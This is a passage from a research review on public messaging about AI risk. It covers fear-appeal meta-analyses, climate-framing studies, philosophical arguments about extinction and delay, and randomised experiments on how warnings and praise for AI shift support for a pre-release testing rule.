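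*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), a larger analysis, reached a similar conclusion after combining 248 samples totalling 27,372 people. The average effect was d = 0.29, which would raise support from 50% to about 61%. The analysis sorted the experiments by many features of the message, the recommended behaviour and the audience, and found no condition in which fear appeals reliably backfired. The lowest average it reported was −0.11, for messages that mentioned death and asked people to give up something that boosts their self-esteem, such as tanning. That average came from 18 samples and could easily be due to chance.

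The analysis also tested a common claim about fear appeals. ORAU's *Extended Parallel Processing Model (EPPM)*, a short guide to the theory, warns that they can backfire if they don't explain how to reduce the risk. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that messages without this information were weaker but still worked on average. The effect was 0.43 with a statement about efficacy and 0.21 without one, or roughly 17 and 8 percentage points. A smoking experiment by Wong and Cappella found a much larger gap. The frightening message had an effect of 0.81 on intentions with strong efficacy information and no effect with weak information.

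Making a frightening message more frightening may not help. In the 21 samples that included at least three levels of fear, the most frightening messages did no better than moderate ones (d = −0.05), although the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a useful gain or a harmful loss. Campaigners who already warn that an AI disaster might kill millions may gain little from warning that it might kill everyone.

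These results don't show that a harm warning works better than a lost-benefits warning, because the comparison groups read nothing, or a neutral or less frightening message, and the analysis did not test fear against hope. Most of the messages were about health, and more than half of the samples consisted of university students.

### Saying that the remedy works

Response efficacy seems to matter more than self-efficacy. Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, examined 158 comparisons with 19,736 people and coded what each message said about the recommended action. Their analysis is only partly independent of the 2015 one, because Albarracín worked on both and they include many of the same experiments.

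| What the fear appeal said | Average effect on intentions and behaviour (d) |
|---|---|
| The recommended action works | 0.35 |
| Nothing about whether it works | 0.18 |
| The action may not work | 0.23 |
| People can easily carry it out | 0.29 |
| Nothing about how easy it is | 0.31 |

Only the statement that the action works made a significant difference. Messages that cast doubt on the remedy still had a positive effect on average, which is mildly reassuring for people who want AI tests but admit that tests can miss things. However, the comparison is mostly between different experiments, and messages that promise an effective remedy may also differ in other ways. Only one experiment in the collection varied the two kinds of efficacy separately.

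If the result also holds for AI, a campaigner should say more about why tests would catch a dangerous system than about how easy it is to call a senator, though the case for tests is hard to make honestly without a track record.

The effect may be smaller for messages about AI policy. Bigsby and Albarracín found an average effect of 0.55 for messages about cancer but only 0.06 for messages about the environment or society, which are the closest to AI policy. Tannenbaum and colleagues, who also counted attitudes, found 0.24 for a similar group. These estimates suggest that a frightening message about a public problem produces a gain of 2 to 9 percentage points.

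### The case against fear appeals

Some psychologists think these averages overstate how well fear appeals work. *Threatening communication* (Peters, Ruiter and Kok, 2013) included only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured behaviour. Six studies qualified. Threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (d = 0.31). Raising efficacy had a larger effect (d = 0.71), but only when threat was high.

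This is a stricter test of the theory, but it draws on only six studies, and they offer little evidence about attitudes such as support for a testing rule. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that messages that stressed only a danger's severity had a clear effect on attitudes and intentions but not on behaviour. A warning about extinction could therefore win agreement in a poll without leading many people to write to Congress.

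Teye-Kwadjo (2022), in *How can we better frame COVID-19 public health messages?*, argues that fear works only if people feel at risk, think the danger is severe, trust the remedy and believe they can use it. Teye-Kwadjo adds that messages almost never meet all four conditions, so health agencies should describe benefits instead. The four conditions are a sensible checklist, but the claim that fear rarely works is hard to reconcile with the average gain from fear messages across 248 samples. The case for describing benefits is also weak, because gain wording had an advantage of only r = .03 in the disease-prevention trials.

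Fear appeals have performed less well in vaccine research. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* (Limbu and Huhmann, 2024) reviewed 54 studies. Of the 38 that measured intentions to get vaccinated, 18 found a significant increase and four found a negligible or negative effect. In one study with a negative result, Chinese adults who saw COVID-19 posters with a fear appeal were less willing to get vaccinated than those who saw posters without one. Another study found that frightening social media posts hardened opposition to vaccination.

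Counting significant results is a crude method, especially when studies are small. Many of the 54 studies also compared loss wording with gain wording, so a null result may mean that both messages worked equally well. Results were significant in about 82% of the studies in non-Western countries and 35% of those in Western ones. Only one study measured vaccination itself, and it found that adding a fear appeal made no difference.

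In a study of meningitis vaccination included in the review, people whose fear rose and then fell were more likely to intend to check whether they had been vaccinated, and more likely to actually check. If that holds for AI, a message should describe the danger first and a believable policy soon after, so that readers' fear falls by the end.

### Dire and hopeful messages about the climate

The best-known evidence that dire messages backfire comes from two small experiments on global warming that Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer published in 2011. They reasoned that many people need to believe the world is just, that a future in which innocent children suffer threatens this belief, and that people can protect it by doubting the science. According to *Examining the Effectiveness of Climate Change Frames* (McCright, Charters and colleagues, 2016), an optimistic message reduced scepticism about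 climate change, while a dire one increased it, but only among people with a strong belief in a just world.

The theory could apply to AI, since a catastrophe that kills everyone regardless of what they deserve would be extremely unjust. But Feinberg and Willer's samples were too small to show how large or common the effect is. The 63-country study provides some larger-scale evidence, because its frightening account lowered support for climate policy among people who doubted climate change. However, it didn't measure belief in a just world, so the cause may have been different.

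McCright and colleagues also describe a clearer case of backlash. Hart and Nisbet told Americans about possible victims of climate change who were either local and similar to them or distant and less similar. Both versions raised Democrats' support for climate policy. The local version had no effect on Republicans' support, and the distant one lowered it. A campaigner might conclude that an AI warning should describe victims its readers can identify with.

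In 2009, Saffron O'Neill and Sophie Nicholson-Cole reported what people in Britain said about images of climate change. Frightening images caught their attention and made the problem seem important, but also tended to make them feel they could do little about it. Images connected to everyday life made them feel more able to act. This research shows how people describe their reactions, but not whether the frightening images would have reduced support for a policy compared with no images.

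In a study published in 2016, Matthew Hornsey and Kelly Fielding tested how people responded to good and bad news about progress in cutting carbon emissions. People who read the good news felt more hopeful but saw less risk, and they were less motivated to act than people who read the bad news. Distress was more closely linked to motivation than hope was.

These findings are easier to reconcile if we distinguish between two kinds of hopeful message. Good news about emissions suggests that the danger is already shrinking, so there is less reason to act. News that a policy would work gives people a way to reduce a danger that remains. That may be why stories of successful campaigns increased advocacy in the American study of 17 climate interventions.

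A lost-benefits warning offers hope about the technology without suggesting that the danger is shrinking, but it also gives readers no reason to think tests would work. If the praise for AI makes catastrophe seem less likely, the warning could have the same weakness as Hornsey and Fielding's good news. Adding a sentence about how the tests would protect the cures should help, for the same reason that it helps a harm warning.

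### Measured and assumed fatalism

Few of these studies measured fatalism, the belief that a danger is large and unavoidable. Feinberg and Willer measured disbelief, the view that the danger is small. People with either view might ignore a call for AI testing, but sceptics need evidence of danger, while fatalists need evidence that testing works.

Participants in O'Neill and Nicholson-Cole's research reported feeling helpless, which is close to fatalism. But people can feel that one person can't do much about the climate without believing that nobody can. For example, a voter could think their own letter is useless and still believe that a law would work.

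Elsewhere, fatalism has only been inferred. It is one possible reason why the frightening account in the 63-country study reduced tree planting. Amodei's claim that belief in doom is self-fulfilling is also untested. To test for fatalism, researchers would have to ask people whether they think anything could still change the outcome.

Such an experiment should include a demanding action, such as writing a letter or giving money, as well as a survey question. A fatalist may tick a box in favour of AI testing because that is easy, so the damage might appear only in the demanding action.

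Hope and anger are easier to measure, and some experiments have measured them. McCright and colleagues report that Myers and colleagues presented climate change as a risk to health, the environment or national security. The health version produced the most hope and the least anger, and the national security version did the reverse. Limbu and Huhmann describe an HPV vaccine study in which loss wording reduced hope, and people then thought less about the message and were less willing to get vaccinated. This is some evidence that people need hope to engage with a warning, although the hope in that study concerned their own health.

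### When opponents answer

Most of the experiments so far tested a message without an opposing one. McCright and colleagues tested four positive messages about climate policy alongside a message that denied climate change. They recruited 1,591 Americans online in 2014 and randomly assigned each to read one of ten invented news articles. A basic article mentioned a scientific report and calls to cut emissions. The other versions added about 300 words on how cuts would help the economy, national security or public health, or fulfil the Christian duty to care for God's creation. Half the articles ended with 142 words of common arguments against climate science.

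People first rated how policies to cut emissions would affect the subject of their article, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Subject of the positive message | Change in rating, message alone | Change in rating, followed by denial |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | 1.16 higher | 0.83 higher |
| National security | 1.00 higher | 0.66 higher |
| Public health | 0.36 higher | 0.21 higher (not significant) |
| Care for God's creation | 0.12 higher (not significant) | 0.47 higher |

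The messages about the economy and security worked well in this study, even against an opposing message. The odd result for the religious message came from people with no religion, and McCright and colleagues suspect it is a quirk of the sample.

But only the economic message raised support for cutting emissions, and none of the messages strengthened belief in climate change or awareness of its consequences. People could accept that a policy would help the economy without supporting it much more. A gain-worded message about AI could likewise convince readers that tests protect future cures but barely change their support for a testing rule.

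The denial text, at less than half the length, weakened all four of the wider views that the researchers measured. Its effect depended on politics. For support for cutting emissions, also on a scale from 1 to 7, the estimated effect was

−0.76 + 0.12 × ideology,

where ideology runs from 1 (extremely conservative) to 7 (extremely liberal). The text therefore lowered support by 0.64 among the most conservative people and by 0.28 among moderates, and had almost no effect on the most liberal. The researchers measured all of this once, straight after people read the article.

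The argument that delaying AI means losing benefits differs from climate denial because it doesn't ask people to reject any science. An experiment on clean energy by Aklin and Urpelainen, which McCright and colleagues cite, may be a closer parallel. Opposing arguments undermined the positive ones there too.

The political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman studied this kind of competition more generally. One of their subjects was a proposal to limit urban growth, which is a useful comparison with AI testing because it would protect open land, which people value, at an economic cost. In 2007, they reported that strong arguments on opposite sides tended to cancel out when people heard them together. A strong argument was more persuasive than a weak one, even when the weak one was repeated.

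In 2010, they reported that when people heard the two sides days or weeks apart, the later message usually had more influence because the effect of the earlier one had faded. People who formed a firm opinion when they heard the first message were more likely to stick to it.

### A lost-benefits warning meets the delay-cost argument

As an invented example, suppose support for the testing rule starts at 50%. The lost-benefits warning raises it by 4 points, and the delay-cost argument lowers it by 4. Each effect halves every week, and the two add together.

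| What voters hear | Support on the day of the vote |
|---|---|
| The warning two weeks earlier, and no reply | 51% |
| Both messages on the day | 50% |
| The warning two weeks earlier, the delay-cost argument on the day | 47% |
| The delay-cost argument two weeks earlier, the warning on the day | 53% |

The order of the messages alone makes a difference of 6 points, which is more than the effect of the warning by itself. A campaign would therefore have to repeat its warning, especially shortly before a vote. Its opponents can repeat their message too, and large AI companies have the money to do so.

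The example treats the two messages as independent, which probably makes the lost-benefits warning look too effective, since both messages open by praising AI's promise. If hearing about cures twice makes the argument against delay lower support by 6 points instead of 4, support falls to 48% when people hear both messages on the same day.

A harm warning of equal strength doesn't help the opponent in this way. But an opponent can dismiss it as science fiction, and that reply is weaker against someone who has just praised the technology. Only an experiment that includes both warnings and both replies could show which warning remains more persuasive.

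A campaigner who wants to talk about cures could answer the objection about delay in advance: "Three months of tests might delay a cure by three months. A disaster could mean that we never get it." People would then hear the comparison before an opponent could describe the delay on its own. They would also have a reason to think the rule is worth the delay, which a warning about lost cures alone does not give them.

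### Who reacts badly, and for how long

The evidence for each of these harms comes from different people, and most researchers questioned them only once.

| Possible harm | Evidence | In whom | How long after the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear appeals backfire on average | Not found | 248 samples, mostly students and health topics | Usually the same day |
| Backlash against a policy | Found in some groups | Republicans who read about distant victims of climate change, and people who doubted climate change in the 63-country study | Straight after |
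| Disbelief after a dire message | Found in small experiments | People with a strong belief in a just world | Straight after |
| Fatalism | People reported feeling helpless, but no experiment here shows that it reduced support for a policy | People in Britain discussing climate images | Unknown |
| Complacency after good news | Found | Readers of news about progress on emissions | Straight after |
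| Anxiety | Found for loss wording compared with gain wording | People in 84 countries during the pandemic | Straight after |
| Lost support after an opposing message | Found | Mainly conservative and moderate Americans who read climate denial | Straight after |

Tannenbaum and colleagues found that messages mentioning death still had an average effect of d = 0.35 more than two weeks later, across 14 samples. The average was 0.16 in 70 samples measured on the same day. These were different experiments, so the numbers don't show that the effect grew, but they do count against the idea that talk of death works briefly and then repels people. Most of those messages asked people to change something in their own lives, though, and a habit such as buckling a seat belt provides a daily reminder that people who once read about AI testing don't have.

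## Experiments on how people judge the loss of humanity's future

The lost benefits discussed so far are mostly cures, which a reader might live to use. Human extinction would also prevent all future lives and achievements, which many philosophers consider the greatest loss of all. In experiments, most people don't judge extinction that way at first, but many change their answer after reading about the future it would prevent.

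### Parfit's three outcomes

The philosopher Derek Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each is worse than the one before, and Parfit asked which step is bigger. At today's population of about 8 billion, the first step means about 7.9 billion deaths and the second adds about 80 million.

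Parfit expected most people to see a bigger difference between peace and a war that kills 99% of people than between that war and one that kills everyone. He thought the second difference was "very much greater". Survivors of the 99% war could rebuild, and the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, while civilisation is only a few thousand years old. Later researchers call extinction uniquely bad if the second difference is greater.

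Parfit thought two very different groups would agree that human extinction would be a great loss. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, and extinction would prevent nearly all of it. The second group cares more about science, art and progress towards a just world, and the greatest achievements there probably lie ahead.

Both arguments assume that the future would be good. Mogensen writes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that Parfit later asked whether the good in all of future history would outweigh the suffering, and leaned towards yes without settling the matter. Mogensen also describes philosophers who think humanity is worth conserving for its own sake.

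### Bostrom's argument about delay

If the future is so valuable, it might seem that we should hurry towards it. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, calculated how much a delay would cost. Our local supercluster of galaxies has about 10^13 stars. If each could support 10^10 people, 10^23 people could live there at a time. A life of a century lasts about 3 × 10^9 seconds, so each second of delay in settling the supercluster loses about

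10^23 / (3 × 10^9) ≈ 3 × 10^13 lives.

Bostrom estimated that each second of delay in colonizing our supercluster would lose over ten trillion potential lives, assuming ordinary human bodies. With simulated minds, the loss would be about 10^29 lives a second. He estimated that a star could power 10^42 computer operations a second and that a human brain needs about 10^17, so the supercluster could support 10^38 minds at once.

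This looks like an enormous delay-cost argument, but Bostrom reached the opposite conclusion. A delay loses only a small part of the future, while extinction loses all of it. As a simple case, suppose the future lasts a billion years and is equally good throughout. A delay of D years loses D / 1,000,000,000 of its value. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves 1% of its value on average. The two are equal when

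D = 0.01 × 1,000,000,000 = 10 million years.

Because galaxies last for billions of years, Bostrom calculated that delaying space colonization by over 10 million years would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by one percentage point. By the same calculation, three months of AI tests would be worthwhile if they lowered that risk by one in four billion.

That result depends on some large assumptions. Future lives must be worth living, and creating happy people must count as good even though nobody would miss out if those people never existed. A life in the distant future must also count for about as much as one today, although Bostrom allows for some discounting. Finally, the delay must be temporary, because a permanent pause would lose most of the same future.

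### What changes for people alive today

Some philosophers hold a person-affecting view, which counts only how our choices affect people who are alive now or will live whatever we do. Bostrom accepted in 2003 that, on this view, extinction might mean losing about 40 years of life for each person alive, a disaster on the scale of poverty or disease. But if advanced technology could arrive in time to extend the lives of people alive now, they would have a reason to want it quickly.

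Bostrom's 2026 paper on superintelligence takes this view. Its comparison of launching now with never launching produced the 97% threshold, but the paper also gives a formula for how long to wait. Let m₀ be today's yearly risk of death (1/40) and m₁ the risk after a successful launch (1/1,400). Let p be the chance that an immediate launch would kill everyone, and r the rate at which safety research reduces that chance. The best wait, in years, is

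t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

or no wait at all if the answer is negative.

If the danger falls by 10% a year, r is about 0.105. The middle column below shows the results for people alive now. The last column uses the same falling risk but counts everyone in a billion-year future.

| Chance that an immediate launch kills everyone | Best wait for people alive now | Best wait if all future lives count |
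|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | About 150 years |
| 20% | About 8 months | About 160 years |
| 50% | About 9 years | About 170 years |

Bostrom left the analysis that counts future generations to later work, so the last column is only an illustration. It leaves out other dangers during the wait and assumes that safety research continues at the same pace for more than a century, which Bostrom doesn't expect. Still, the columns differ so much that the choice of whom to count matters more than the level of risk.

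The person-affecting calculation also leaves out the distinction Parfit cared about. Bostrom notes that the risk in the model can stand for the expected share of people who die. A 97% chance that everyone dies is then no worse than the certain death of 97% of people, even though the survivors in the second case could rebuild. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom describes Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom says the analysis doesn't support any particular policy by itself.

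Campaigners who worry that talk of cures will make people impatient therefore have a reason to mention future generations as well. A three-month delay is a much weaker objection when the whole future is at stake, but only for an audience that cares about people who don't exist yet.

### Testing Parfit's prediction

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) first asked 183 Americans about human extinction. About 78% called it bad, and on average they rated how strongly humanity needs to prevent it at 6.0 out of 7. Participants expected the future to be about as good as the present, and those who expected a better future tended to think extinction was worse (r = 0.51).

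In the main experiment, 1,251 people in the UK considered a version of Parfit's comparison that didn't mention nuclear war. They ranked three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. The second outcome used 80% instead of Parfit's 99% to make recovery more believable. Participants who put no catastrophe first and extinction last then said whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dying, or between 80% and everyone dying.

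Each person read one of five versions, assigned at random. The control group read only the three outcomes. In the second version the victims were zebras, and in the third the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. The fourth added a reminder to consider the long term, and an explanation that humanity could recover from losing 80% of its people but not from extinction. In the fifth, people read that if humanity survived, it would go on for a very long time in a world better than today's "in every conceivable way", with no war, crime or depression.

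Schubert and colleagues repeated the experiment with 855 Americans and ran a shorter version with 196 Oxford students and 71 people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. They recruited this last group through an effective altruism newsletter and social media groups. The table shows the share in each group who found extinction uniquely bad.

| Version | UK public | US public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing the risk |
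|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Long-term reminder | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Utopian future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Parfit was right about how most people judge extinction. Schubert and colleagues think people focus mainly on the victims' death and suffering, and that this is why more participants found extinction uniquely bad when it affected zebras or resulted from sterilisation. The sterilisation result was weaker in the US, where the difference from the control group could be due to chance.

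The reminder roughly doubled the share in both countries, and the description of utopia raised it much further. In a blog post also titled *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert calls the public's views on the subject "relatively unstable", perhaps because most people have hardly thought about it. People who did better on puzzles with a tempting wrong answer were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad, so further thought might lead more of the public to that view.

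Among people devoted to reducing extinction risk, the description of utopia made no significant difference, since nearly all of them already found extinction uniquely bad. Schubert and colleagues suggest that this judgement may be a key reason people do this work. Being in the movement could also lead people to the judgement, because many of its members have probably read Parfit or Bostrom.

### What the percentages leave out

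These percentages cover only the people who gave the expected ranking. In the UK, that was 83% of the control group, 78% of the reminder group and 87% of the utopia group. Among the students, it was 66% of the control group and 85% of the utopia group. This gap is a problem because the two groups of students being compared are no longer fully random. The percentages would be lower if everyone were counted and the people left out were treated as not finding extinction uniquely bad.

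| Version | UK public | US public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 19% | 16% | 24% |
| Long-term reminder | 39% | 33% | – |
| Utopian future | 67% | 60% | 65% |

The effects are still very large compared with anything in the health or climate experiments, but the question was unusual. Participants compared two differences, so their answers can change even if they think extinction is no worse than before. In the utopian text, humanity would recover fully after losing 80% of its people, and some readers may have decided that this catastrophe was less bad than it first seemed. That would be awkward for a campaigner, because a reader who learns to focus on the long term might worry less about an AI disaster that kills millions but doesn't end civilisation.

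Besides describing a happier world, the text turned a possible recovery into a certain one and added that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture. The 27-point gap between the reminder and the utopian version in both countries may therefore come only partly from the quality of the future.

Most importantly, participants had to assume a utopian future. A real audience can doubt it, and the Americans in the first survey didn't expect the future to be much better than the present. The experiment shows that a wonderful future would matter to people if they believed in it, but not that a short message can convince them of it or that those who are convinced will support a testing rule.

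### Moral judgements and public priorities

No independent team appears to have repeated the comparison. The closest follow-up, *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026), shares an author with the original. Between 66% and 70% of people in two American samples and one Chinese sample said that extinction in the next century would be bad. Americans who rated a list of possible reasons rated three as strongest: the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who die. People seem to recognise the loss of the future as a reason once they see it on a list.

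People don't necessarily prioritize reducing the risk of extinction over other issues. In one sample, 63% agreed that it should be "the very highest priority" of governments and society. But when another sample ranked eight issues, it came sixth, below healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. Support can look much stronger in a survey that asks about extinction alone than it would be if extinction had to compete with other issues for money or attention.

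Coleman and colleagues then tried to change people's priorities. In an experiment, 1,000 Americans said how likely human extinction would have to be before preventing it became society's top priority. Half of them first answered the same question about the death of everyone in a city of a million. Answering the city question first lowered the median answer for extinction from 20% to 9.5%, so people did respond to the difference in scale. But when participants weighed extinction against issues such as healthcare on a scale from −3 to 3, the average was 0.64 among those who had answered the city question and 0.54 among the rest, a difference that chance could easily explain.

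In another experiment, with 568 Americans, some participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the probability of a disaster by the harm it would do. Their priorities (−0.69) were almost the same as the control group's (−0.68). The lesson also appears to have made extinction seem less likely to them. Their median estimate of its probability this century was 5%, compared with 12% in the control group.

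Neither experiment described a good future, so the utopian text might have done better. But a message that greatly changes a moral comparison may not change people's priorities. Priorities stayed the same even when people accepted that a much smaller risk of extinction would deserve to come first.

More encouraging evidence comes from research on longtermism, the view that protecting the long-term future is a key moral priority. Syropoulos, Law and Young (2025), in *Longtermist education interventions increase concern for and action to protect future generations*, found that teaching people about this view can affect their actions as well as their views. *Responsibility to future generations* (2024) reported surveys in which Americans who felt more responsible for future generations were also more supportive of conservation policies (r = 0.47), but gave little or no more to charity (r = 0.08,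 which chance could explain). Supporting the AI testing rule is more like supporting a conservation policy than donating, so people who feel responsible for future generations may be more likely to support it.

A message about future generations might also divide people less by party. In the same research, conservatives felt less responsibility than liberals for reducing climate change (r = −0.45), but the gap was much smaller for responsibility to future generations (r = −0.21). All four figures are correlations, so they don't show how anyone would react to a warning about AI. Concern for future people also doesn't easily turn into law. Kyle Fiore Law and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mapping and increasing Americans' actual and perceived support for initiatives protecting future generations* that such concern is widespread, yet most countries, including the US, have failed to enact comprehensive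 measures to protect future generations.

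## Randomised experiments with messages about AI

No published experiment appears to have tested either a lost-benefits warning about AI or the delay-cost argument. But researchers have randomly assigned people to read frightening, hopeful, admiring or critical messages about AI, and the results are more direct evidence than research on vaccines or carbon taxes.

A message can change opinion compared with no message, change it more than a rival message does, and have a lasting effect. An experiment that shows one of these effects may not show the others.

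### Fear, hope and a mixture of the two

The experiment that comes closest to comparing a harm warning with a lost-benefits warning is from a University of Oxford master's dissertation, which its author, Johanna, summarised on the Effective Altruism Forum. Johanna randomly divided 1,200 Americans into four groups. The control group read no article. The other three groups each read a different article, all of which explained that AI was advancing rapidly and that future systems could cause a catastrophe, either through use by bad actors or by getting out of control. The fear article covered only the risks, the hope article also highlighted promising work to reduce them, and the mixed article moved from fear to hope.

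"Hope" therefore meant hope that people would make AI safe. It didn't mean hope for cures or wealth, so the dissertation doesn't compare a harm warning with a lost-benefits warning.

The fear article raised perceived risk the most, followed by the mixed article and then the hope article. People rated the existential risk from AI on a scale from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high). Among those who read the fear article, 9% chose 7, compared with 2% of the control group, and the share who chose 1 was a third of the control group's. The effect might have been larger if readers had found the fear article more credible.

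Support for regulation followed a different pattern. Johanna asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration approves drugs and medical devices, a policy close to the testing rule. All three articles raised support compared with the control group. Support was highest after the hope article, but the differences between the articles were not statistically significant.

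Feelings of hope don't seem to explain why the hope article did well. People who felt more afraid tended to support regulation more. The hope article's advantages were that readers found it more credible and were more confident that regulation would work. This fits the extended parallel process model, in which fear leads to action when people trust the remedy. However, Johanna randomised which article people read, not how confident they were in regulation. Someone who already likes regulation will probably say that it works, so people's support may partly explain their confidence.

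The fear article had the strongest effect on support for a six-month pause on some AI development. Support for a pause was higher among people who felt more fearful and lower among those who felt more hopeful. Perhaps people who have just read that experts are working on the problem see less need for a pause. The fear and hope articles both slightly increased people's intentions to learn more about the risks and to talk about them.

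Johanna acknowledges that the study was a first attempt, done in one summer, and that it tested too many things without solid hypotheses. A reader on the forum pointed out that it also used only one article for each emotion. The hope article's results could therefore have come from something else about it, such as a clearer explanation.

A campaigner for a pause might still take this as some evidence for using fear. For a testing rule, giving people a reason to think the tests would work seems at least as important.

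### How many people a comparison needs

Each group in the dissertation's experiment had only about 300 people, which may have been too few to detect any differences in how the three articles affected support for regulation.

Suppose two groups of n people read different messages and answer on a rating scale. Even if the messages work equally well, the two averages will differ a little by chance. The standard error measures the typical size of that chance difference. In standard deviations, it is √(2/n), which is about 0.082 for groups of 300. By the usual convention, a difference is statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, or 0.16 in this case. For an 80% chance of passing that mark, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger:

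(1.96 + 0.84) × √(2 / 300) ≈ 0.23

That is about 9 percentage points if support starts at 50%, which would be a very large difference between the effects of two short messages. If the true difference were 0.1, or about 4 points, an experiment of this size would detect it less than a quarter of the time. Any statistically significant estimate would also exaggerate the difference, because an estimate must be at least 0.16 to be significant.

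| True difference between two messages (d) | Approximate difference in percentage points | People needed per group for an 80% chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.23 | 9 | 300 |
| 0.10 | 4 | 1,600 |
| 0.06 | 2 | 4,400 |

A d of 0.06 is equivalent to an r of .03, the average advantage of gain wording in the disease-prevention trials. With a yes-or-no question, the groups would have to be more than 1.5 times as large to detect the same effect, because a yes-or-no answer gives less information than a rating.

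Seeing a message rather than no message usually has a larger effect than seeing one message rather than another, so an experiment can easily detect the first effect and miss the second. This may have happened with regulation in the Oxford study.

An experiment comparing the harm warning, the lost-benefits warning, the gain-worded message and the delay-cost argument with one another and with a control group would need about 22,000 people to detect differences as small as 0.06. That would be expensive but realistic, since the recent American study of 17 climate interventions had more than 31,000 participants.

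### Does praise for AI reduce support for regulation?

A lost-benefits warning praises AI before describing a disaster, so campaigners have reason to worry that the praise will make people want less regulation. Several experiments have tested praise without the warning.

In an early experiment, reported in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (2021), Bingaman and colleagues showed some Americans a sentence about AI improving lives and others a sentence about its dangers, including the possible end of humanity. Support for developing AI was 59% among people who read about the benefits, 55% among those who read about the dangers and 58% among those who read neither. Adding pictures of menacing robots from films made no difference.

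An experiment in May 2024 with about 3,000 Americans used longer messages, which are a stronger test than a single sentence. Some participants read an invented news article of roughly 400 words on how AI would improve health care, jobs, public safety and education. Others read a parallel article on how AI would make them worse, and a control group read only a definition of AI.

The favourable article raised people's support for developing AI by 0.24 points on a 7-point scale, but it had no significant effect on how important they thought federal regulation was. It also didn't change their agreement that scientists should understand all the problems that might arise before releasing more AI applications, a statement close to the principle behind the testing rule. The critical article raised agreement with that statement by 0.31 points.

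The survey ended early for anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. The control group had no article to read, so people who remained in the other groups may have been more patient or more interested in AI than those in the control group. That could have distorted comparisons with the control group, though it affects the comparison between the two articles less.

*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) tested messages about AI and the environment on 2,142 Americans. The positive text described how AI could save energy and monitor the environment, and the negative text described its electricity use and carbon emissions. Some people read that the information came from a scientist and others that it came from the news, but the source made hardly any difference.

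Brodeur and colleagues write in their summary that positive messages lowered support for regulation, but the detailed results are less clear. On a scale from −100 to 100, the positive text lowered support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies by 4.2 points, which was not significant at the usual threshold (p = .069). The negative text raised support by 5.4 points, which was significant (p = .027). They used one-sided tests, which check for an effect only in the predicted direction and so make significance easier to reach. On a two-sided test, the negative text's effect would narrowly miss the threshold.

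The difference between the two texts is clearer than the difference between either text and no message, because the texts pushed opinion in opposite directions. People who read the negative text supported regulation nearly 10 points more than people who read the positive one, and a rough calculation from the published figures suggests that chance is very unlikely to explain the gap. A harm warning and a lost-benefits warning both recommend precaution, so the gap between them should be smaller and harder to detect.

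The largest experiment was about jobs. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the US, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Participants read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement by an invented politician, or no statement. The optimistic politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote AI and automation. The pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers. Participants had to answer questions about the statement correctly before continuing, so they probably paid more attention than voters usually do.

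| Subject of the messages | What researchers measured | Effect of praise | Effect of the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in daily life | Importance of federal regulation (1 to 7) | Not significant | 0.21 higher |
| AI and the environment | Support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies (−100 to 100) | 4.2 lower (not significant) | 5.4 higher |
| AI, automation and jobs | Share who think politicians should intervene | 2.6 percentage points lower | 6.7 percentage points higher |

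Compared with a control group, the warnings raised support by very roughly 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations, while praise lowered it by at most 0.1.

In the three experiments, praise made people like AI more without doing much to reduce their wish for regulation, which is fairly good news for someone who wants to mention cures. As with GM food, people can want a technology and also want it checked. The optimistic statement about jobs made people less likely to want politicians to intervene, but it also slightly increased support for measures such as stronger regulation and breaking up large technology companies, though that increase was only borderline statistically significant. This result is harder to interpret because "intervene" could include promoting AI as well as restricting it.

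None of the favourable texts opposed regulation on the grounds that delay leads to deaths. This argument could lower support for testing more than praise alone does, because it gives people a reason to oppose the rule.

Brodeur and colleagues also found that the negative text, although it was about energy, lowered people's expectations of AI's effect on humanity by 10.5 points on the same 200-point range, as the affect heuristic would predict. The positive text had no such wider effect. A warning about harm might similarly weaken the argument that delaying AI means losing its benefits.

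### Combining praise with a warning

The balanced statement in the jobs experiment is the closest of these messages to a lost-benefits warning. It described the future as uncertain, listed possible gains and losses, and promised to promote AI and protect workers.

In the control group, 64% of people wanted politicians to intervene. The balanced statement raised that by 4.0 percentage points, compared with 6.7 for the pessimistic one. With around 2,700 people in each group, the 2.7-point gap between the two statements is slightly larger than chance would usually produce. Adding praise for AI to a warning therefore seems to have reduced the warning's effect but not eliminated it.

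The balanced politician said that AI might bring both good and bad things. A lost-benefits warning might do better because it explains that the danger matters when the bad would destroy the good. Readers may not notice the difference, however.

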